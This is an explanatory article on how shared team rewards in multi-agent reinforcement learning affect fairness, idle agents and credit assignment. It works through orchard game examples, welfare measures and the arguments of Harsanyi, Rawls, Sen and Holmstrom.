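# Why shared team rewards can make trained agents treat individuals less fairly

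## What is a shared team reward, and what counts as treating individuals fairly?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the area of machine learning in which several decision-making agents learn to act well in a shared environment, roughly as the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it. An agent here is a program that observes and acts, such as a character in a simulated game, the controller of a drone, or one of several copies of a language model dividing up a job. Whoever trains the team must choose the number each agent learns from. One common choice is a shared team reward, which is the sum or average of what all the members earned, given as the same number to every member.

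A shared reward trains each agent to make the team succeed. When an agent learns alone, the reward that trains it matches what it gains or loses, but under a shared reward the two can differ. Both may leave out what happens to the people the agents serve or affect.

### Learning from reward

Three agents, A, B and C, share an orchard beside a river. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. Apples grow only while somebody keeps the river clean, and cleaning earns no points.

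*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup for a single agent, here C. C receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action. The environment changes, C receives a new observation, and a reward function scores what C did. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one full run of the game.

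In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network that gives every possible action a probability, and training raises or lowers those probabilities. The size and direction of each change depend on the advantage, which is how much better things went after an action than expected. The expected result is called the baseline, and a second network, the critic, often supplies it. If the critic predicted 4 points for C and C finished with 1, the advantage is −3, and training makes C's actions in that episode less likely. (Real algorithms do this step by step, but the example uses one figure per episode for simplicity.) Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of learning unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) rely on this in their own designs in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*.

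With A and B back in the orchard, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which each agent has its own observations, policy and payoff, and the next state depends on what all the agents do. C's environment now keeps changing while C learns, because A and B are learning too.

### Cleanup and Commons Harvest

The orchard is a simplified version of Cleanup, a game that appears throughout this research along with a companion game, Commons Harvest. Much of the later work takes its rules from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), in which five agents share a grid and each sees only the area around itself.

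In Cleanup, the apples and the river are in different parts of the map, so an agent at the river cannot eat. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each time step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at that level they stop growing. Every episode starts with the waste just past this level, so no agent can earn any reward until one has cleaned the river. The agent that cleans misses apples it could have eaten, while agents that stay among the trees benefit from its work.

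In Commons Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. The agent that takes the last apples gains at once, but everybody loses the later harvest. An agent that holds back gives up immediate reward, and others may eat the apples it left. Both games also let agents fine one another with a beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. Versions differ in map and team size (Mohamed and colleagues use seven agents in Commons Harvest), so raw apple counts from different papers are not comparable.

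Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, in which an individual must give up some reward to provide something for everyone. Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals are tempted to deplete a shared resource. Both are sequential social dilemmas, which Hughes and colleagues define by dividing the possible policies into cooperating and defecting ones. All agents must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than a cooperator does when the others exploit it. Defecting must also bring a higher payoff than cooperating when many others cooperate ("greed"), when few do ("fear"), or both. To check that their games qualify, the researchers forced agents to cooperate or defect. In Cleanup, for example, they removed some agents' ability to clean, then compared the payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the mix changed.

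### One number for the team, or one for each member

Suppose A, B and C have found two ways to play. If they take turns cleaning the river, each eats four apples and the payoffs are (4,4,4). If C does nearly all the cleaning, the payoffs are (6,6,1), which is slightly more efficient because nobody walks back and forth. The collective return, the sum of the individual payoffs, is 12 when they take turns and 13 when C does most of the cleaning.

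Under individual reward, each agent learns from its own payoff. If the team drifts from turn-taking to the second arrangement, where C does all the cleaning, C's payoff falls from 4 to 1. Its advantage is then −3, so training makes C less likely to go to the river. This protects C for a while, but it also removes the only cleaner, and the apples stop growing if A and B do not take over.

Under shared reward, all three agents learn from the sum, 13, or from the mean, 4.33. For a team of fixed size, this choice only changes the scale. After the same drift, C's training signal under the mean rises from 4 to 4.33 while its own payoff falls from four apples to one, so training strengthens the behaviour that caused C's loss. The total does not depend on how the members divide it, and here the division that is worst for C happens to have the larger total.

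Mixed reward lies in between. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of such games, include a version called reward exchange: each agent keeps a share s of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. For an agent i in a team of n, the training reward is

s × (i's own payoff) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' payoffs).

Setting s = 1 gives individual reward, and s = 1/n gives the team mean. With three agents and s = 1/2, the payoffs (6,6,1) become training rewards of 4.75, 4.75 and 3.5, so C still does worse than under turn-taking, which gives everyone 4. When s falls below 0.4, meaning C keeps less than 40 per cent of its own payoff, C's training reward is higher under the arrangement in which it does the cleaning. This threshold depends on the game's payoffs, so no value of s is safe in general.

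### Two different group means

The phrase "group mean" refers to two different things in this literature. One is a reward that averages what three parties, A, B and C, received. The other is used in training language models.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced that use of the word in Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method designed to avoid the computing resources a critic requires. The model writes a batch of answers to each mathematics question, 64 in that work, and a scoring model gives each answer a reward. The baseline is the batch's mean reward. An answer's group-relative advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers get +1 and the bad ones get −1. Some variants, including *VERPO* (2026), skip the division and would give +0.5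 and −0.5. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

Those four answers are alternative attempts by one model at one question, and a low score harms none of them, so subtracting their mean does not combine the interests of different parties. If a training run does combine such interests, it does so earlier, in the reward.

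The two can occur in one recipe. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train a language model to work as an organisation, with a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists that it hires, all running on the same model weights. They sum the rewards of every agent and, in most of their training environments, compare the sums across a group of 16 attempts at the same task. The resulting advantage applies to all the text the agents wrote, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. In the orchard, the same procedure over four episodes with totals of 13, 12, 12 and 11 has a baseline of 12. The episode that ended (6,6,1) gets an advantage of +1 before any scaling, and training reinforces everything that A, B and C did in it. C's loss disappears when the rewards are summed within the episode, and the comparison between episodes is harmless.

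### What can be unfair

Fairness in this field usually concerns how returns are distributed among agents, not how large the total is (*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, 2025). Unequal payoffs are the obvious case, and they can be extreme. Mohamed and colleagues trained five Cleanup agents on a mixed reward, which was each agent's own payoff plus a term that rises with the others' average earnings. This design was the most productive in their comparison, at 1,530 apples per episode, but the team split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing for the whole run.

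Payoffs and work went together there, but they don't have to. In a two-agent Cleanup experiment, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found that a penalty on unequal rewards evened out the apples mainly because the free-rider left some of them to its partner. The penalty did much less to increase cleaning, so work needs to be measured separately. In *OpenSocialJax*, a test of language-model teams in extended versions of both games, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the "effective number of cleaners", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each agent's share of the cleaning. If A, B and C each do a third, the number is 3. If C does 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, it is about 1.5. A low number is not unfair in itself, because an agent can specialise in cleaning and still get its share of apples. The researchers also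 look at total cleaning to tell specialisation from free-riding.

Credit can also be wrong, which is a problem with the training signal rather than the apples. If B idles through a good episode under a shared reward, B's idling gets the same positive advantage as C's cleaning. The problem grows with the size of the team. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward in teams of drones and attributes the weaker results of shared reward to the difficulty of telling whether any one agent contributed when there are more of them. Misplaced credit takes nothing from C directly, but it matters because it affects which agents end up working and which end up idle.

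Comparing the agents' payoffs can miss harm to people outside the team. Suppose C cleans the river by sending the waste downstream to a village. The payoffs may still be (4,4,4), and every comparison among the three agents will come out even. This case also differs in moral weight, because an agent's payoff in a simulated game is only a number unless it stands for something a person gains or loses.

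### Scoring a division of payoffs

A welfare function turns a list of individual payoffs into one score. The collective return is the simplest. Another is the lowest payoff, which is what the worst-off member gets. Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs, or their geometric mean, which for three agents is the cube root of the product.

The Gini coefficient measures only inequality. It is the sum of the payoff gaps between every pair of agents, counting each pair twice, divided by twice the number of agents times the total payoff. For (6,6,1), C is 5 behind both A and B, so the gaps, counted twice, add up to 20, and dividing by 2 × 3 × 13 = 78 gives 0.26. The coefficient is 0 when all payoffs are equal. With three agents its maximum is 0.67, when one of them has everything, and it comes close to 1 only in large groups.

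| Payoffs to A, B, C | Collective return | Lowest payoff | Gini coefficient | Nash welfare (product) | Nash welfare (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4,4) | 12 | 4 | 0 | 64 | 4.00 |
| (6,6,1) | 13 | 1 | 0.26 | 36 | 3.30 |
| (6,6,2) | 14 | 2 | 0.19 | 72 | 4.16 |
| (1,1,1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The unequal division (6,6,1) has a higher collective return than (4,4,4), but the equal division is better on the other measures. Those measures do not always agree with one another. If C gets one extra apple, as in the third row, the unequal division becomes better on Nash welfare, while the equal division is still better on the lowest payoff and the Gini coefficient. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026), which applies these measures to matching patients with donors, accordingly places Nash welfare somewhere between maximising the total and protecting the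 worst-off.

The last row shows that the Gini coefficient means little without the total, because a team scores as well for sharing three apples evenly as for sharing twelve. The kidney-exchange paper points out that even when nobody receives anything, the score is a perfect 0. In the OpenSocialJax version of Cleanup, a team of GPT-6-Sol agents divided its apples as evenly as a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents did, but collected far fewer.

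A single zero payoff makes Nash welfare zero, whatever the others receive, so Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each payoff before taking the geometric mean and subtract 1 afterwards. With this formula, (6,6,1) scores 3.61 instead of 3.30. Their team that split into eaters and cleaners scored 70, although its agents averaged about 300 apples each.

The period over which fairness is measured can matter more than the choice of measure. Guo, Fang and colleagues compute the Gini coefficient within a single trial, whereas Mohamed and colleagues first average each agent's return over many episodes. Suppose A, B and C keep the efficient arrangement but take turns as the cleaner. Each episode still has a Gini coefficient of 0.26, but over three episodes each agent averages 4.33 apples, so the coefficient is 0. These averages are also better than (4,4,4) on the total, the lowest payoff and Nash welfare.

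## Why is a team total indifferent to who gets what?

A team total is the sum of what the members earned, so it doesn't depend on who earned what. If one of C's apples goes to A instead, (4,4,4) becomes (5,4,3) and the total is still 12. Twelve whole apples can be divided among three agents in 91 ways, and only one of them is equal. A team that learns from the total gets the same reward for all 91.

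A division therefore affects training only when it changes the total. Moving from (4,4,4) to (6,6,1) raises the total from 12 to 13, and the training signal reflects only that one extra apple. The team would earn the same reward from (7,6,0), which leaves C with nothing.

Economists and philosophers call the rule of maximising the sum utilitarian. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) illustrates it with a group of three agents who repeatedly choose between two options. The first gives 1 point each to agents 1 and 2, and the second gives 1 point to agent 3 alone. Always choosing the first option produces the highest total, 2 points a round, but agent 3 gets nothing. Alternating evenly gives everyone an average of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If each agent controls a third of the choice, the averages are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, for a total of 1.67. Making the averages equal reduces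 the total by a quarter in this example, so a designer who cares mainly about output has a reason to maximise the total.

The sum does not favour any particular member. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that a welfare function should have. Efficiency means that the score rises when someone gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that it stays the same when two members swap payoffs. Equity means, roughly, that it rises when payoff moves from a better-off member to a worse-off one. A plain sum is efficient and impartial, but it generally fails on equity because such a transfer does not change the total.

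### Why the split usually ends up uneven

Some divisions produce a higher total than others, so chance alone doesn't decide who gets what. The more productive divisions often have members doing different jobs. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) works out when this happens for teams that spread their effort over several tasks. One function turns the members' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another turns the task scores into the team's reward. Different roles earn a higher reward than identical ones when a task's score is higher if a few members supply most of the effort, and the team's reward is higher if the task scores are balanced.

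Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between cleaning and picking. A task's score is the larger of the two efforts put into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If both agents split their effort equally, each task scores 0.5 and the team's reward is 0.5. If one cleans and the other picks, the reward is 1. Now suppose instead that a task's score is the smaller of the two efforts and the team's reward is the higher task score. If both agents put all their effort into the same task, the reward is 1, but if one cleans and the other picks, it is 0.

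The orchard is closer to the case in which specialists do better, since one agent at the river can keep the apples growing for everybody and walking back and forth wastes time. Specialising makes payoffs unequal in the orchard because picking is the only job that earns a payoff, but it does not have to do so in other settings.

Learning can also widen small differences between agents. Suppose only A and C can clean, and the team total is 13 when exactly one of them does and 10 otherwise. Early in training, A happens to clean with probability 0.45 and C with probability 0.55. The expected total is 11.65 when C cleans and 11.35 when C doesn't, so training makes C clean more. For A the figures are reversed, so training makes A clean less. The gap grows until C always cleans and A never does. The total is the same whichever agent cleans alone, so the chance difference at the start determines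 which one becomes the cleaner. If A had started slightly ahead, it would have been A.

Under individual reward, C's falling payoff would push against this, but nothing does under a shared reward. The split between eaters and cleaners that Mohamed and colleagues found under a mixed reward shows how far such a division can go. The problem can be partly avoided if the agents are copies of one network with nothing to tell them apart. Their roles may then depend on where each copy starts, in which case the agents can swap roles from one episode to the next.

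### When a total does favour equality

Diminishing returns can make an even split the best one. The economist Amartya Sen describes the standard case in *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979). A group divides a cake, and each further slice adds less to a person's utility, meaning how well off the cake makes that person. Total utility is highest when one more crumb would add the same amount to each person's utility. If everyone gets the same utility from the same amount of cake, that happens at equal shares. The orchard would work this way if an agent's payoff were the square root of the apples it ate. The total payoff would then be 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for (4,4,4) and about 5.9 for (6,6,1).

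Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because it depends on everyone being alike. Suppose C gets half as much benefit as the others from any given number of apples. The total benefit from twelve apples is then highest when A and B get about 5.33 each and C gets 1.33, so C benefits less from apples and also gets fewer of them. Sen's own example is a disabled person who gets half the utility that a "pleasure-wizard" does from any given income. Maximising the sum gives the pleasure-wizard more of the money. This result depends on the disabled person gaining less from additional income, which Sen points out will not always be the case. Someone who is badly off may gain more from the next pound than anyone else, and then maximising the sum favours that person.

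Some tasks need equal effort from everybody. If three agents lift a crate that rises only as high as the weakest lift allows, extra effort by the other two is wasted, and the total is highest when all three lift equally. But equal effort doesn't determine how they share the proceeds.

The conflict disappears entirely in a common-payoff game, where the rules give every member the same individual payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that maximising welfare and maximising the shared reward are then the same thing. What remains is to get agents that act separately to settle on the same optimum. Pooling the rewards in the orchard makes it look like such a game during training, since all three agents now learn from one number. The apples are as unequal as before. (A designer can also build diminishing returns into the reward on purpose, which changes the objective.)

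### Sum and mean when the team can change size

For a team of fixed size, the sum and the mean rank every outcome the same way. They can rank outcomes differently when members can join, leave or be eliminated. If four agents receive payoffs of 10, 10, 10 and 2, the sum is 32 and the mean is 8. Removing the last agent lowers the sum to 30 but raises the mean to 10. A team that learns from the mean of its current members can therefore raise its reward by losing anyone who earns less than average, as long as the others' payoffs don't fall.

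In the orchard, that condition protects C for a while, because the apples stop growing without a cleaner. But if the average covers only the agents still present at the end, C loses that protection just before the count. Removing C then raises the mean from 4.33 to 6. One fix is to keep dividing by the original number of agents and count a missing one as zero. Losing the fourth agent then lowers the mean from 8 to 7.5, so the mean again falls when the sum does.

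The sum has the opposite weakness, because any new member with a positive payoff raises it, however small the payoff, unless the others lose at least as much. Sixteen agents earning 2 each have a total of 32, more than the 30 earned by three agents with 10 each. The choice of measure matters more for a system that can create or hire its own members than for a game with five fixed players.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up

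There is an old dispute over whether the sum is the right thing to maximise when the individuals are people. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each individual and society as a whole follow expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. He also assumed that when two gambles are equally good for every individual, they are equally good for society. It follows that the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

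Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why people's utilities are added together. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least, so the outcome in which both get coconuts counts as zero. In one gamble, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. The two gambles are equally good for each of them, so they must be equally good overall. Half the value of pleasing both therefore equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob, which means the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two values. If it also makes no difference which person has which level of well-being,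 everyone's utility gets the same weight.

An egalitarian can object to the step with the coins, because the proof has to treat two gambles as equally good even though Ann and Bob always end up equal when the coin decides for both together and never end up equal when it picks one of them.

Sen also objected that the utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles and need not equal amounts of well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a higher sum of utilities (4.47) than one person with 10 and another with none (3.16), although the sum of well-being is 10 in both cases. The theorem is then compatible with giving priority to the worse off. It does link risk to inequality, since anyone who thinks that a sure, moderate level of well-being is better than a double-or-nothing gamble must also favour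 the worse off. Getting to plain utilitarianism requires arguing that the gamble is exactly as good as the sure thing, which few people find plausible at first.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism by starting with the utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and assuming that it extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then implies that outcomes are ranked by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This answers the objection that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it will not persuade someone who already rejects the utilitarian ranking.

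### Separate persons and fair chances

One person can sensibly accept a painful year for a better decade, because the same person suffers the loss and gets the benefit. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argues that utilitarianism wrongly extends this reasoning to a whole society, as though one impartial spectator felt everybody's desires. The distribution of satisfaction then matters only indirectly, and a large enough gain for many can make up for a loss of liberty for a few. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The classical utilitarians at least preferred the more equal distribution when two totals were the same, but a shared team reward has no such tie-breaker.

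Utilitarians reply that they take everybody seriously by giving equal interests equal weight. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, also criticised maximin, the rule Rawls proposed in place of the sum, which chooses whatever is best for the worst-off person. He argued that it would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in any way, including people in reasonably good health. This is a serious objection to maximin, but it does not justify using the sum. As Sen observes, a rule that gives some weight to disadvantage and some to efficiency already departs from utilitarianism.

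The economist Peter Diamond gave the example of a government that has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. The government can give the good to A outright or toss a coin. Exactly one person gets the good either way, so the two policies are equally good on Harsanyi's assumptions. Yet many people think the coin toss, which gives both people a chance, is fairer.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, build a welfare function that ranks the coin toss above giving the good to A. One version multiplies the sum of the squares of the individuals' expected utilities by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds twice the product of each pair's expected utilities. With λ = 0.5, giving the good to A scores 0.5 and the coin toss scores 0.75, whereas simply adding the expected utilities gives 1 in both cases.

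One reply to Diamond is that if tossing a coin is fair, tossing it again must also be fair, so nobody would ever receive the good. Epstein and Segal answer that the claims are no longer equal once one person has won a fair toss. Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery of birth. Epstein and Segal do not think it is. Under their rule, society should use a lottery only when the options are equally good for society, and after the lottery of birth they may no longer be.

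A problem much like Diamond's arises in the orchard. The total is 13 in every episode whether C always cleans or the agents draw lots for the job each time. Other welfare functions can score these two arrangements differently if, as with taking turns, they are applied to each agent's average over many episodes. Siddique and colleagues argue for scoring averages, which means accepting an uneven result in every episode as long as the results even out over time.

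### What carries over to artificial agents

Harsanyi's proof is about the sum of what is good for individuals. An apple in a simulated game may be good for nobody, and if so, the proof gives no moral reason to maximise the number of apples. The designer may still have a good practical reason to do so, because the apples stand for work somebody wants done.

Rawls's objection has little force for such a team, because several controllers that one owner runs for one purpose are much like a single person who accepts a hardship now for a benefit later. Ikeda (2010), in a Japanese paper on Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism, takes the objection to be about justification, in that each person may demand reasons that make sense from their own position. If C has no point of view, nobody is owed an explanation for the time C spends at the river. Rawls also meant his principles for the basic institutions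 of a society and warned that they might not suit smaller associations.

The arithmetic in Sen's and Diamond's examples still applies. Maximizing a team total directs resources to whichever agent gets the most from them, and the total is the same whether one agent always does the unrewarded job or all of them take turns. A designer may care who does the job for practical reasons, since a team with only one practised cleaner will struggle if that agent breaks down. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) suggests another practical reason, that cooperation lasts only when its burdens and benefits are fairly distributed. That is plausible for members who can withdraw when they do badly, but it applies much less to an agent that learns only from the team's total, because it isn't trained on its own losses.

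Artificial agents might turn out to have interests, in which case the objections about persons would apply to them too. Their payoffs would still be a poor guide to how well they were doing, because a designer chose those numbers to produce behaviour, so dividing the apples equally would not show that the agents had been treated well.

The case is much clearer when each agent acts for a person. Suppose A, B and C each arrange home care for one patient, and each apple stands for an hour of care. Then (6,6,1) gives one patient a single hour so that the three together get thirteen instead of twelve. Rawls's complaint applies fully, because one patient loses hours while the other two gain them. Sen's complaint also applies, because if the system counts health gains instead of hours, a patient whose health improves less with each hour may get fewer hours.

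## Why can one shared reward leave some agents idle?

An agent on a team can end up idle for two reasons. A free-riding agent benefits from others' work but contributes little because contributing would reduce its own reward. A lazy agent contributes little because it never learned to do so from the training signal, whether or not idling would increase its reward. Sharing the reward removes the incentive to free-ride, but it also makes it harder for an agent to learn how much its own work adds to that reward.

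### When idling pays

Suppose each of five agents can work, which lowers its own reward by 1 and produces a benefit of 3 that the five split equally. An agent that works gets 0.6 back, so it loses 0.4. If each agent is trained on its own reward, it learns to idle, although each would get 2 if all five worked. If the agents are instead trained on the sum of all five agents' rewards, one agent's work adds 3 − 1 = 2 to its training reward, so it no longer gains by free-riding.

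The pool has to include the costs. If each drone in a team of five learns from the team's average output minus its own energy use, an effort again changes its training reward by 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If it learns from total output instead, the change is 3 − 1 = +2. Choosing between the sum and the mean only changes the reward's scale when the pool contains everything, but it can determine whether an agent works when some costs stay private.

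The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982) analysed the same problem for people who share what they produce, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Each member chooses how hard to work and cares about money minus the cost of effort. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and pay can depend only on total output. If the payments always add up to exactly what the team produced, no way of sharing the output can sustain the effort levels that maximise output minus everyone's costs, because at least one member will always gain by doing a little less. Border's (2004) notes on the article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give the full proof.

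The five agents show why. When all of them work, output is 15, and if any one of them stops, it is 12. To keep an agent working, its pay must fall by at least 1 when output drops to 12. Nobody knows who stopped, so this has to hold for all five at once, and total pay must fall by at least 5. But output has fallen by only 3. (A benefit of 6 per effort would have been enough here, because each agent can only work or not work. In Border's proof effort varies continuously. Near the best level, working slightly less saves a member about as much as it costs the team, so the necessary pay cuts add up to about n times the lost output in a team of n.)

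Holding back some of the output can give each agent a reason to work. If each agent gets 2 when output reaches 15 and nothing otherwise, anyone who idles saves 1 and loses 2. When everyone works, the team produces 15 and receives 10. Holmstrom concluded that this gives firms with a partly separate owner an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the workers. The scheme is fragile, though, because if the others are idle, one agent cannot reach 15 alone and has no reason to work. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the conclusions also depend on attitudes to risk. When members dislike risk, a scheme that distributes all the output can sometimes sustain the best effort by punishing all but one member when output is low.

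Unlike Holmstrom's employer, a designer of artificial agents can often measure each agent's costs and include them in the pool. The designer can also give all five agents the full 15, because a training reward is just a number and nobody has to fund the total of 75.

### When training does not teach an agent to work

Even with the motive gone, an agent has to learn that its work helps. The orchard agents use policy-gradient methods, in which the update after each episode is the advantage multiplied by a direction term. The direction term is the change in the agent's settings that would make the action it took more likely.

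Suppose C cleans or idles with equal probability, and a single setting controls the odds. With the usual formula for converting a setting into a probability, the direction term is +½ when C cleans and −½ when it idles. Cleaning adds 1 point to the team total. If C is alone, the expected total is ½, so cleaning has an advantage of +½ and idling has −½. The update is ½ × ½ = ¼ when C cleans and (−½) × (−½) = ¼ when it idles, so every episode moves C towards cleaning by the same amount.

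With teammates, C's update also depends on X, the amount by which their contributions in an episode exceed what was expected. The update becomes ¼ + ½X when C cleans and ¼ − ½X when it idles. X averages zero and is independent of C's choice, so the average update is still ¼, but individual updates now vary. If each of the other n − 1 members adds independent variation with variance σ², the variance of C's update is ¼(n − 1)σ².

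With σ = 1 and a bell-shaped distribution, the update points the wrong way in 36 per cent of episodes when C has two teammates and 46 per cent when it has 32. With 32 teammates, C needs 16 times as many episodes to learn as accurately as it does with two. Using the team mean instead of the sum doesn't help, because it shrinks C's own effect and the noise by the same factor.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a more general result that does not require contributions to be independent or to add up. They compared learning from the value of everyone's joint action with learning from a value that averages over what the teammates might do. The first method has extra variance that is at most proportional to the number of teammates, and this limit also depends on the square of the largest difference a teammate's action can make. A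 particular team may do better than the limit, but *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) found that variance did grow linearly with team size in a simulated congestion game. The number of episodes per update then has to grow with the team to keep the error constant.

This noise cancels out in the long run, but it can do lasting damage early in training. If C happens to idle in several episodes when A and B do well, training makes C idle more. The average push back towards cleaning is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that C cleans. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, this push drops from 0.25 to less than 0.05, while the typical noise falls by only a little more than half. An agent that has drifted into idling therefore produces little evidence of what its work could achieve.

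Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe another way an agent can become lazy, even without noise. If two football players learn from their team's goal count and one becomes the better scorer, shots by the weaker player lower the team's expected reward. Training then discourages those shots, so the weaker player never gets the practice it needs. The reward accurately reflects the weaker player's current skill, but not how much it could improve. Sunehag and colleagues saw this in a simple experiment where one central learner controlled two agents. One agent learned something useful, while the other stayed idle because its own exploration interfered with the first agent.

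With shared rewards, agents can also learn useful work that they would miss with individual rewards. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studies a world with two places, where visiting one makes a reward available at the other, much as cleaning does for the apples. An agent on its own gets nothing for that visit, but a team member gets a share if a teammate collects the reward at the same time. This is more likely in larger teams. But as teams grow, the average reward also evens out, until an agent gets nearly the same reward whatever it does. Beyond some size, this can outweigh the benefit of having more teammates.

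A free-rider and a lazy agent can look the same. One way to tell them apart is to freeze the teammates' policies and train the idle agent for longer, with enough exploration to give it practice at working. If it learns to work, it was lazy. If it stays idle, the designer needs to check whether working would lower its training reward because the work has a downside that only this agent bears, or because the team doesn't need the work. For example, if one agent is enough to clean the orchard's river, a second may be right not to help.

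### Working out who contributed

Credit assignment is the attempt to replace the team's single number with a signal that reflects each agent's own part. Suppose A is the only agent that can pick apples, while B and C can both clean, and one cleaner is enough. The team collects 12 apples if A picks and at least one of the others cleans, and none otherwise. In one episode all three work. The credit each agent gets depends on the method:

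| Training signal | A (picks) | B (cleans) | C (cleans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Difference reward | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| COMA advantage | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 |

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's difference reward as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. Without A there are no apples, so A gets 12. Without either B or C there are still 12, so B and C each get nothing. If B stops cleaning, there would be no apples without C, so C's difference reward rises to 12. A and C would then each get 12 for the same 12 apples, so difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's reward.

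The method works because the quantity subtracted does not depend on what the agent did. Anything the agent does to raise its difference reward therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount, and much of the noise from its teammates cancels out. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the method is difficult to use in practice because someone has to simulate the missing alternative for every agent and choose the default action that stands in for "without C". Idling is an obvious default in the orchard, but a car in traffic may have no obvious default.

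Their own method, COMA, avoids both difficulties with a critic. During training, the critic receives the whole situation and every agent's action, and estimates the resulting return. To evaluate C's action, it keeps the others' actions fixed and averages its estimates over everything C might have done, weighted by C's current probabilities. This average is C's counterfactual baseline. If each agent works with probability ½, A's baseline is ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6, so picking has an advantage of +6. Each cleaner's baseline is 12, because the other was cleaning anyway. After training, the agents can act on their own observations without the critic.

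Kuba and colleagues proved that, with this baseline, the extra variance no longer depends on team size if the critic is exact. The agent's own exploration still adds noise. In their small example, an agent takes an action worth 2 with probability 0.8, and two others, worth 1 and 100, with probability 0.1 each. The baseline is 11.7, so the usual action gets −9.7 and the one worth 100 gets +88.3. Their alternative baseline gives more weight to actions the agent seldom takes, which cuts the variance from 1,015 to 673. Counterfactual baselines remain common, and *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses COMA as the standard example.

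Value decomposition learns to split the team's value into parts, instead of estimating what would have happened otherwise. In Sunehag and colleagues' Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN), each agent has a network that scores its possible actions from its own observations. Training adds up the scores for the actions the agents took and adjusts all the networks until the sum predicts the team's return. Each agent can then choose its highest-scoring action, which gives the same result as a central controller maximising the sum.

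The split does not always fit the task. With A picking, the team gets 0 apples if neither B nor C cleans and 12 if one or both do. If training covers the four combinations of B and C equally, the closest sum predicts 3, 9 and 15 apples for zero, one and two cleaners, so a second cleaner appears to add 6 apples when it adds none. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's score rises. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes this condition as a way to keep each agent's best choice consistent with the team's. A function that levels off at 12 meets this condition, so QMIX can represent this case.

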